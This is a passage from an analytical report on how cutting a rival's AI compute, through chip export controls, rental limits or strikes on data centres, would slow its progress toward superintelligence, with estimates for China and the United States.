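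These figures cover algorithms only. A developer with fewer chips also trains less, so it needs better software to compensate. Putting the same losses of research effort into the formula, again with β at 0.8, gives an overall slowdown of 3.0 with human researchers and 4.1 with automated ones. The illustrative values used earlier gave 3.5 for a fivefold cut, so the two approaches are consistent. They aren't fully independent, though, because the online calculation checks its exponent against the survey behind *AI 2027*, which comes from the same group as the AI Futures Model.

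Spending offers another way to estimate the elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a developer spends its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves up to two-thirds for compute. The time-horizon paper uses an estimate for OpenAI that is nearly the reverse, about two-thirds labor and one-third compute. That paper also implies a β of about 1.05, if researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work. With that β, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 4.7 if compute's share is a third, and by 6.9 if it is two-thirds.

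All these estimates describe small changes, or changes while compute was growing fast. The study of sudden cuts applies a constant elasticity to a 90% loss of chips, with the caveat that this might not hold if the cut happened today. Developers would presumably cancel their least useful experiments first, so later losses would hurt more than earlier ones. Suppose ζ is 0.4 until two-thirds of the chips are gone, and 0.8 for the rest of a tenfold cut. Research effort would then fall about fourfold, instead of the 2.5-fold that a constant 0.4 implies. A survey that asks researchers what they would do with more compute doesn't measure this effect.

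Better data would be fairly cheap to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. AI companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff, though this would cost more. Until they do, every slowdown factor in this field depends partly on researchers' guesses about a situation they have not experienced.

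### How fast software is improving

According to the study, the main source of uncertainty in its result is a different parameter, the current rate of software progress. This rate affects the slowdown through β. The slower software has improved for a given growth in research effort, the faster ideas must be getting harder to find, and the higher β is. With a higher β, a developer can make up for less of its lost compute with better algorithms.

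Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast software improves, which differ enough to change the size of the slowdown. For pretraining alone, the first stage of training, they list rates of 1.5x a year for small models, 2.5x for the largest, and 3x overall. For all the software that goes into a model, they list 3.5x and 10x. If research effort has been doubling each year and ζ is 0.6, a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 7.1 when software improves 1.5x a year, 5.7 at 3x, and 4.9 at 10x.

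The individual estimates are also imprecise. The 3.5x figure, from the time-horizon paper, has a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x a year.

This uncertainty remains even with a simpler model. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its developers say only some of them have a basis in data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight. It assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates, and in most of its simulations AI efficiency rises by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035.

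### Whether compute limits algorithmic research

These parameters reflect a disagreement about how AI research works. On one view, researchers have more ideas than they can test, so experiments limit the pace of research and a shortage of chips slows progress. On the other, clever researchers can choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and learn more from each one, so very large numbers of AI researchers might make rapid progress with a fixed stock of chips.

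Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well researchers can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. The strength of this response is the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means researchers can largely replace missing compute, and a value below 1 means they mostly can't.

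Whitfill and Wu tested whether researchers can substitute for compute, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers. When they measured research compute directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so the two were good substitutes. In the second version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. The elasticity was then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

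The data don't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The result would not be distorted if the true ratio were constant but different from a third, but it could be seriously distorted if the ratio changed over the decade.

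How well researchers can substitute for experiment compute matters less for a compute cut than for an intelligence explosion. Good substitution protects a rival that relies on human researchers, but a rival with automated researchers loses them along with its chips. In the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a tenfold cut in compute for both experiments and automated researchers reduces research effort tenfold, however well one can replace the other. This is before accounting for researchers duplicating each other's work. A government that hopes to slow a rival by taking away its chips therefore has more reason for confidence if the rival has already automated its research.

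The second version measures experiments relative to the size of the developer's largest training runs. If a developer with a tenth of the chips makes its largest models ten times smaller, it can still run as many experiments at close to that size as before. Taken literally, this version implies that the developer's software progress need not slow until it also runs short of researchers. With β at 0.8, a tenfold cut in chips would then slow overall progress by a factor of only 2.8. If the developer keeps training models of the old size, however, it can run only a tenth as many relevant experiments. Evidence that experiments are a bottleneck therefore doesn't by itself show that a smaller developer will make slower algorithmic progress.

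Developers' use of their chips suggests that they find experiments very valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. They report similar proportions for Chinese companies. They also note that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. Elasticities estimated before this change may already be out of date.

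Forethought, a research organisation, is more optimistic about progress without new chips. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it has grown. If that continued after AI had taken over AI research, each advance would provide more than enough research effort for the next, and progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The first developer to fully automate its AI research could then create far better systems within months. Forethought accepts that limited experiments and long training runs would slow this.

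More recent studies cast more doubt on whether the acceleration would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably an exaggeration. Even that figure amounts to only 9% a point when spread over the 16 points its models had gained, though the gain per point seems to be increasing. In Tadepalli's simulations, the acceleration sustains itself 49% of the time. The result depends most on how fast software efficiency is improving. A self-sustaining acceleration never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement, but happens in 85% of the fastest fifth. His model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it leaves out any shortage of compute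 for experiments or training.

The delay from a given slowdown factor depends on how long the rival would have taken to go from automated research to superintelligence with all its chips. A factor of six adds two and a half years if that step would have taken six months, and 50 years if diminishing returns would have stretched it to ten years. The delay for a secret project with only a tenth of a normal developer's chips depends on the length of that step in the same way.

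In Tadepalli's model, losing chips postpones an acceleration in progress but can't prevent it. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each advance helps with the next, not on the size of the compute stock.

That may be wrong if the best algorithms work only at large scale. The estimates of 1.5x progress a year for small models and 2.5x for the largest suggest that some of them do. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

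C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Beyond that point, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips, however many ideas its researchers have. A tenfold cut in training compute would lower this ceiling a hundredfold, so a rival could remain permanently short of a capability that it would have reached with all its chips.

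But the historical pattern may reflect what researchers chose to look for. Leading developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. A rival that expected its shortage to last would have strong reason to look for algorithms that work well on fewer chips, and past data from companies with growing supplies are weak evidence of how many it would find.

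## Denying a rival chips

A chip control slows a rival's AI only indirectly. It limits how many chips the rival can buy, smuggle, rent or make. The rival's developers divide the chips it accumulates, and the largest project's share determines how fast the rival's best models improve. The main published accounts of China each cover only some of these steps. Supply forecasts stop at the number of chips, while scenarios start from a national share of compute and give a lead in months without calculating one from the other.

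### From a rule to a stock of chips

Epoch AI's smuggling study traces nearly 300,000 H100e of smuggled chips through indictments and press investigations. That is about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those two sources. Adding the study's middle estimate for all smuggling, 660,000 H100e, gives China a total stock of about 1.9 million. The study's range for smuggling would put that total between 1.5 million and 2.8 million.

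Rented chips are much harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives lower and upper bounds of 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower figure would add a third to the compute China owns, and the upper one would make the total almost six times as large. Cloud providers don't publish the true figure or, as far as the author knows, give it to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government would need something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme to find out.

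The size of this rented stock became much more important on 16 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to chips, described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The president of Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

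How far losing access to rented chips would set Chinese developers back depends on how many they rent, which nobody knows. Losing all of them and replacing none would cut the developers' compute by a factor of 1.4 if they had been renting 670,000 H100e, and by a factor of 5.8 if they had been renting 9 million. With the illustrative values from the previous section (ζ = 0.6 and β = 0.8), the slowdown factor would be about 1.3 in the first case and 4 in the second.

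In practice, a rival would replace some of the chips it was denied. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, so data centres in neighbouring countries bought them and rented them out. A model that subtracts every blocked chip without counting the replacements will overstate the slowdown.

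### How soon a control takes effect

Controls on finished chips work fastest. A 2025 estimate from an online debate about export controls is that a company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install new chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. A ban on chip sales would therefore start to affect Chinese models after a year or two. A ban on renting would avoid the delay for buying and installing chips, because it takes away chips that are already running. If overseas data centres cut off their Chinese customers when the 90 days run out in mid-February 2027, new models should be affected between August 2027 and August 2028, though customers who use existing models would notice sooner.

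Controls on chipmaking equipment take much longer to have an effect. China lost access to the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, in 2019, and the effect on its leading chipmaker, SMIC, was apparent by about 2023. Under the same estimate, equipment controls from 2025 would reduce chip output in the late 2020s and affect AI models around 2030.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor, probably comes between the two. The United States restricted its export in December 2024. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, cites an estimate that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of this memory.

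These lags mean that the value of a control depends on when the important capability arrives. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period in 2027 and 2028. On that timeline, new equipment controls would come too late, and only chip controls would matter. The group thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces its rules strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. That delay would matter a great deal to a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2034. The group concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period slips into the 2030s.

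### What China can make for itself

McGuire projects Chinese output from the public product plans of Huawei and Nvidia. He multiplies the rated speed of each planned chip by an assumed number of chips, and he uses two sets of numbers for Huawei.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
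| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its chip count grows faster than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. When McGuire wrote in December 2025, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expects it to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. In the middle case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

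This calculation estimates China's chip supply but not how much the controls slow China, which would require a baseline without them. A fall in China's output relative to Nvidia's tends to lengthen the American lead, but China's output still grows several-fold between 2025 and 2027 in both cases. As a possible starting point for a baseline, McGuire mentions that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue from China before the controls. If China still took that share of Nvidia's output, it would get five or six times as much new compute in 2026 as Huawei would supply even in the high case.

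Epoch AI reached a similar figure in a forecast updated in September 2026, but it describes the manufacturing limits in more detail. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, including chips made with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Memory is the main constraint, and with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production should catch up somewhat by 2030. The main limit then becomes the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI expects to trail Nvidia's by three to four years throughout.

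Processors are a looser constraint than memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 a month. Many of the dies on those wafers won't work, since SMIC's yields were below 50% in mid-2025, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman. But SMIC has enough spare capacity that Huawei could tolerate many defective dies if it had the memory. However, CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists both lithography machines and memory as hard bottlenecks. SMIC can't move to the smallest circuits without these machines, which limits how fast each chip can be.

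Huawei's progress in 2026 has been a little better than McGuire's middle case. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported in May that the company aimed to make about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. McGuire assumed 500,000 chips of the 950 series in his middle case and a million in his high case. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026) reports that in September Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from the last quarter of 2027 to the first. McGuire had expected that generation to be Huawei's first to beat Nvidia's H200. But an earlier launch doesn't guarantee large numbers of chips, and Huawei still has production bottlenecks.

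### What three million H200s would add

Responding to President Trump's decision to allow H200 exports, McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Nvidia lists about the same arithmetic speed for the H200 and the H100, so the sale would supply about 3 million H100e. The high case for Huawei in 2027 is four million chips, each with less than three-quarters of an H100's rated speed, so even that would provide less computing power than the sale.

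McGuire describes the sale as a boost of two to three years, which should be read as years of chip supply. The effect on the American lead would be much smaller. China owned about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, and three million more would multiply that stock by 2.6. With effective compute growing 13x a year, the simple formula for converting a compute ratio into a lead gives about four and a half months. McGuire calculates the added compute but assumes that it would help Chinese developers close the gap with American models, and he doesn't estimate by how much.

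This estimate depends most on the number of chips exported, which has been far below three million. By May 2026 the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 in total, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, but gave no reason. If Beijing lets in the 600,000, the same formula gives an effect of a little over one month.

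The Chinese government did much of the restricting itself. It wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it reportedly worries that H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities. When China earlier refused the weaker H20, McGuire dismissed the refusal as almost certainly a ploy to get better chips. That explanation became less convincing when the United States approved better chips and China still held most of them at the border, although China may have been holding out for even better ones. Forecasters who treated American permission as the only limit got 2026 badly wrong. One expected H200s to provide about 60% of the compute China acquired that year, and Huawei's chips only about 25%.

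### AI 2027 and the pooling of China's chips

Unlike the supply forecasts, the *AI 2027* scenario also models how each country divides its chips. Dean's *Compute Forecast* calculates the growth rate of the world's compute stock from annual growth of 1.35 times in chip efficiency and 1.65 times in chip production. It projects that the stock will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

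To estimate China's share, Dean credits the country's four largest technology companies with 9% of the world's compute in late 2024. Another 9% is owned outside the United States and China, and he adds half of it because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably rent it or smuggle it home. This gives China about 14%, which falls to 13% by the end of 2027. About a third of China's starting compute in *AI 2027* is therefore offshore, and this is the part that the November 2026 rule threatens.

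*Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, supports the steady share with an argument about spending. It estimates that Chinese companies spend a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and that the controls make their compute 60% more expensive. On these estimates, the United States adds 6.4 times as much compute as China, close to its existing fivefold advantage.

On these figures, the controls explain little of the gap. Without the 60% surcharge, the American advantage in new compute would be 4x instead of 6.4x, a difference equal to only about two months of lead at 13x growth. McGuire would object that the spending gap is itself a result of the controls, since Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. If he is right, the controls have a larger effect, but neither source estimates what Chinese companies would have spent without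 them.

In *AI 2027*, China then pools its chips, as described earlier, which leaves one Chinese project with 10% of the world's compute against 15 to 20% for the largest American company. The pooling begins in 2026 and is nearly finished by 2027, while American companies stay separate. In 2024 no Chinese developer had close to as much compute as the American leaders. The AI Futures Project put DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5 to 10% and Google at about 15%.

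Dean's forecast uses slightly different numbers. In it, China devotes 90% of its compute to advanced AI by the end of 2027, which gives that effort 12% of the world total, or 12 million H100e. The American advantage is then only a factor of 1.25 to 1.7. The forecast gives China's starting share as 20% in one place and 40% in another.

From these ratios the AI Futures Project arrives at a Chinese lag of three to six months, and it publishes no formula for this step. The simple formula gives somewhat less, two to three months at 13x growth. It also allows a comparison of the scenario's main assumptions:

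| Case | Largest Chinese project, share of world compute | Largest US project, share of world compute | US advantage | Lead at 13x growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in *Why America Wins* | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 | 2–3 months |
| China pools half as much, or has half as many chips to pool | 5% | 15–20% | 3–4 | 5–6.5 months |
| Both countries pool two-thirds of their chips | 10% | 50% | 5 | 7.5 months |
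| China's leading developer stays at 1% | 1% | 15–20% | 15–20 | 13–14 months |

The size of the lead depends most on whether China pools its chips. Halving China's entire stock of chips adds about three months to the lead, while a failure to pool them adds about eleven. That China will pool them is an assumption about its politics, which the chip forecast can't test.

The lag could be longer than the formula gives because the Chinese project gets most of its compute only in 2026 and 2027, so it has fewer past experiments to build on than a developer that had the same number of chips all along. It could be shorter because Chinese spies steal American algorithms and finished models in the story. The model calculates how many chips each country has, but its creators chose the lag of three to six months, which may well be a sensible judgement about how these factors balance.

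#### Do national totals mislead?

The strongest criticism of chip counts is that they ignore how far each country pools its chips. A state with 15% of the world's chips that put them all in one place could make faster AI progress than a country with 75% split among competing companies. The AI Futures Project accepts this point and says that it made the assumptions most favourable to China: weak American enforcement, almost complete pooling in China and hardly any in the United States. Relaxing any of them widens the American lead. If the United States responded to a Chinese national project with its own, it would regain its fivefold advantage.

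Pooling chips also has drawbacks for the state that does it. A national project with most of China's compute would have to take chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and others that use them to serve customers and run recommendation systems, and combine Nvidia and Huawei chips that run on different software. Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese-made chips were spread among dozens of developers in 2025, and thought that this, along with defects, made it hard to train leading models on them.

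Evidence from 2026 suggests little pooling so far. The American licences for the H200 went to ten companies, and a limit of 75,000 chips each would keep the chips dispersed. The largest project described in the press is DeepSeek's plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. By their rated speed, 160,000 of them amount to at most about 120,000 H100e, well below 1% of the world's stock, while the scenario needs 10% by 2027. A secret programme could exist, but it would need about as many chips as China is known to own.

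American compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter, whereas Dean had expected its share to fall from 21% to 18% by 2027. Google uses much of its compute for other products and cloud customers, so its AI developers have less than a quarter. The ratio still seems to understate the American side and overstate the Chinese side. Dean's projection of the world total was closer, at 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, compared with the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI's data imply.

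#### Talent as a substitute

Readers of *AI 2027* also objected that China could make up for missing chips with more researchers. The AI Futures Project doubts that China has better researchers than the international pool that American companies hire from, and it points out that algorithmic ideas leak quickly between companies. In the group's model, a thousandfold increase in top research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers run short of compute for experiments. The group concludes that a hypothetical two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers".

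That conclusion is too hasty. If a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress 25-fold, and each doubling has the same proportional effect, then twice the talent makes progress 1.4 times as fast and four times the talent makes it 1.9 times as fast. These effects are large compared with a compute disadvantage of only 1.5 to 2 times. The better objection is that China may not have such a talent advantage.

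### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *2028*, which presents two scenarios in which American policy determines the size of the US lead over China in AI. *2028* estimates that US models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese models at the time. In the first scenario, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

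Two sets of policies produce the difference in model capability. The first reduces China's compute by stopping chip smuggling, closing off overseas data centres and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. The second restricts distillation, in which Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. In the second scenario, the United States adopts neither set and also loosens its controls on chip sales. Anthropic also recommends promoting exports of American AI, but this affects which country's products the world uses more than it affects the lead in capability.

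Anthropic says a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" if the United States and its allies act, but it publishes no calculation behind that range. The closest figure it gives is an unnamed study's estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At 13x growth per year, an 11-fold advantage is a lead of about 11 months, just short of the range. A 12-month lead would need a 13-fold advantage, and a 24-month lead a 169-fold one.

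A widening gap would make a lead of 12 to 24 months easier to reach. In the earlier example of unequal growth rates, a tenfold advantage became a lead of about 17 months after two years. Anthropic argues that the gap will widen because more compute yields better algorithms, and better models then help to build their successors. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, the same figures as McGuire's high case. But Anthropic assumes the slowdown in this scenario and gives no growth rates for either country's capability, so a reader can't tell whether it expects a lead of 12 months or 24, or what would have to go wrong for the lead to be only six months.

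Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because it sells access to its models and Chinese developers offer cheaper ones. The measures it recommends would limit those competitors' access to chips, stop them copying its models' outputs and promote American products abroad. Nvidia had the opposite interest when its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. These interests don't make either company's argument wrong, but outsiders should be able to check the calculation behind a forecast that supports its publisher's lobbying.

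Events since May have moved American compute policy towards the first scenario. The November rule addresses the overseas data centres that Anthropic complained about, where Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models. Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments removes, at least for now, a supply that the second scenario relied on. Huawei's faster schedule favours the second scenario, but its output is too small to offset much by 2028.

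Distillation probably affects Anthropic's range more than any other input. In the earlier example, it cut the lead from 11 months to five with no change in anyone's chips. Anthropic suggests that tighter chip controls would also help against distillation, because it requires a minimum amount of compute. But Anthropic doesn't say how much, and training on another model's answers takes far less compute than discovering the methods behind them.

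## Destroying a rival's compute

An attack on a rival's data centres would stop the existing chips that chip controls leave running. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on the possibility of such attacks. A state with sole control of a superintelligence might overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets close. A government that foresees the sabotage has less reason to race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

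Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states threaten to retaliate after an attack under nuclear deterrence, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. The strength of that threat therefore depends on how long an attack would delay the project, which the original proposal doesn't estimate. Hendrycks and Khoja write that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years", but three months and three years would call for very different policies. The model of data centres as strategic targets described in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* is qualitative, so it can't narrow the range.

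### The strike model

The 2026 strike study estimates the delay by removing the destroyed compute from a forecast and recalculating software progress. The delay is how much later the rival reaches a given level of effective compute, such as the one that the AI Futures Project associates with superintelligence.

For the baseline, the study takes the growth of world compute from Dean's forecast and estimates each country's share. China's share falls from about 14% to 9% by the date of the attack, because the author expects tighter controls to reduce its imports, smuggling and overseas rentals.

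The study assumes that an attack destroys 90% of a country's compute, and does not estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. It also assumes that the victim sticks to its original building schedule whatever the cost. The author expects real attacks to scare off private investors, so the delay would be longer than modelled unless the government replaced their money.

### Four kinds of loss

Destroying even 90% of existing compute has little effect on the date of superintelligence, because factories keep delivering more chips each year than the year before. To see how fast the damage fades, suppose a country's chip stock would otherwise multiply by 2.25 each year, the rate in Dean's forecast. One attack hits data centres and destroys 90% of the stock. Another hits chip production and stops 90% of new supply for at least three years. The table gives the victim's chips under each attack as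 a percentage of what it would otherwise have had. These figures are illustrative, not results from the study.

| What the victim loses | Day of the attack | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing compute | 10% | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| Chip production | 100% | 50% | 28% | 18% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both, and 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

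In the first case, the victim regains its pre-attack number of chips within ten months. After two years, its stock is only three months behind where it would have been without the attack.

A rival that loses chip production has no less compute on the first day, but the shortfall grows every year. In the study, the largest delay from attacking chip production is nearly ten times the largest delay from destroying existing compute. That delay comes from an early attack, before factories have made most of the chips the rival will need. An attack has much less effect once AI systems are powerful enough to alarm a foreign government, because the rival has already installed most of those chips by then.

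Combining the two attacks doesn't raise the largest delay by much, but the delay shrinks more slowly as superintelligence gets closer. The table suggests this is because destroying existing compute matters far more when less time remains. If superintelligence is three years away, the victim of a combined attack reaches it with 10% of its chips instead of 18%. If it is one year away, the victim has 10% instead of 50%.

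The longest delays come from continued destruction, in which the attacker destroys 90% of the rival's compute at the start and then 90% of the new compute that arrives each month, while chip production is also reduced. Each additional percentage point of loss does more damage than the last, since going from a 90% loss to a 95% loss halves the remaining compute. Such a campaign would have no natural end and, according to the paper, would make peace much harder to negotiate.

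### Why the estimates run from six months to seven and a half years

Overall, the author estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. None of the scenarios produces a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. But in a comment on the study of sudden compute cuts, the author gives a delay of about 7.5 years, falling to six months.

These figures are compatible because they describe different attacks at different times. The comment describes a severe attack in which the leading developer loses 90% of its present and future compute and chip production is also attacked. Such an attack delays superintelligence by about 7.5 years if it happens early, but by only six months if it happens just before the final training run would have finished. The three-year limit applies to attacks at any time in the last year, including those several months before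 the end. The range of one to five years is a rule of thumb, and 7.5 years probably lies outside it because few governments would launch so severe an attack so early.

The slowdown factor of about 6 for a tenfold compute cut provides a partial check on the strike model. A developer five weeks from its goal would need about 30 weeks after such a cut, a delay of just under six months, which fits the model's result for a late attack. The fit is worse for early attacks, where a factor of 6 would produce a delay of 7.5 years with 18 months of progress left and 25 years with five years left. These delays are longer than the strike model's at least partly because the factor assumes that the developer never gets another chip, while the strike model assumes that the victim keeps building.

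Software also keeps improving after an attack, so the victim needs less and less computation to reach superintelligence. This matters most in the final year, when AI systems do much of the research and software improves fastest. The study's conclusion is conditional on such an acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulations, described earlier, the acceleration sustained itself only about half the time. If software progress hit diminishing returns instead, the victim would have to wait for new chips, and attacks would delay it for longer than the study suggests.

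### Pooling the surviving chips

A government whose data centres are under attack can take the surviving chips from their owners and give them to its leading developer. In the study, that developer receives 90% of the country's remaining compute and of any added later, and it stops serving customers so that it can use all its compute for research. If these changes happen in the same month as the attack, they nearly cancel the delay from losing both existing compute and chip production.

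For example, suppose the leading developer starts with a quarter of its country's compute and uses 37% of that, the study's figure, to serve customers. The rest, about 16% of the national total, goes to research. An attack then destroys 90% of all compute in the country. Without pooling, the developer would keep a tenth of its research compute, but with pooling it would get 9% of the old national total, which is 57% of its original research compute. Pooling therefore reduces the slowdown factor from 6 to about 1.5, using the same illustrative parameters as before (ζ = 0.6 and β = 0.8).

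A weaker attack can backfire. If it destroyed half the country's compute in this example, pooling the rest would leave the leading developer with almost three times as much for research as before. The developer would be worse off only if the attack destroyed more than four-fifths of the national total. The study finds the same danger in attacks on chip production alone. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might frighten the US government into giving one company more compute than it would ever have had in peacetime.

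A state can use emergency pooling as a defence only once. In *AI 2027*, China has already put two-thirds of its chips into a single project. If that project used them all for research and an attack destroyed 90% of the country's compute, emergency pooling would leave the project with about 13% of its former research compute, which gives a slowdown factor of almost 5. If a government would have pooled its chips even without an attack, the scenario's baseline should include that pooling. A Chinese national project would therefore be a stronger competitor but easier to delay, because China would lose the reserve that its scattered chips now provide.

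The study probably overestimates how quickly surviving chips could be transferred. They would be in different places, under different owners and in use for other work, and combining Nvidia and Huawei chips would still be a problem in a war. A transfer that took a year would do little for a developer that had been months from superintelligence.

### Who gains from the delay

The study measures how late the victim reaches superintelligence. The attacker cares at least as much about its lead over the victim, which also depends on the attacker's own losses.

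If China trails the United States by three to six months, as in *AI 2027*, a six-month American delay, the shortest in the severe case, would be enough for China to catch up if its own progress continued unchanged. That is unlikely because an attack on Taiwanese chip production would slow both countries, and American retaliation against Chinese data centres would slow China further. The author expects China to end up further behind than it started. The author also considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible, because China would face many more targets than the United States would, and its forces are much less able to operate far from home.

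A strike would be easier for the United States, though still enormously difficult against a nuclear power. But as the leader, the United States has less need of one. If both countries lost the same share of their compute, both would reach superintelligence later, probably in the same order.

### Whether a delay is enough to deter

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay by David Abecassis, argues that sabotage can probably delay a rival's project but not stop it. A state that believes superintelligence will decide its survival may accept the delay and continue. Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments in a fictional crisis. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and progress slowed, but he had yet to see it halt. As he admits, the sample is small, and it reflects what players and organisers expect more than what an attack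 would do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need to prevent superintelligence to be useful. They want to hold it off "for some years", until states can agree on limits and verify them. They also argue that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, so the threat of an attack would slow the project even if no attack happened.

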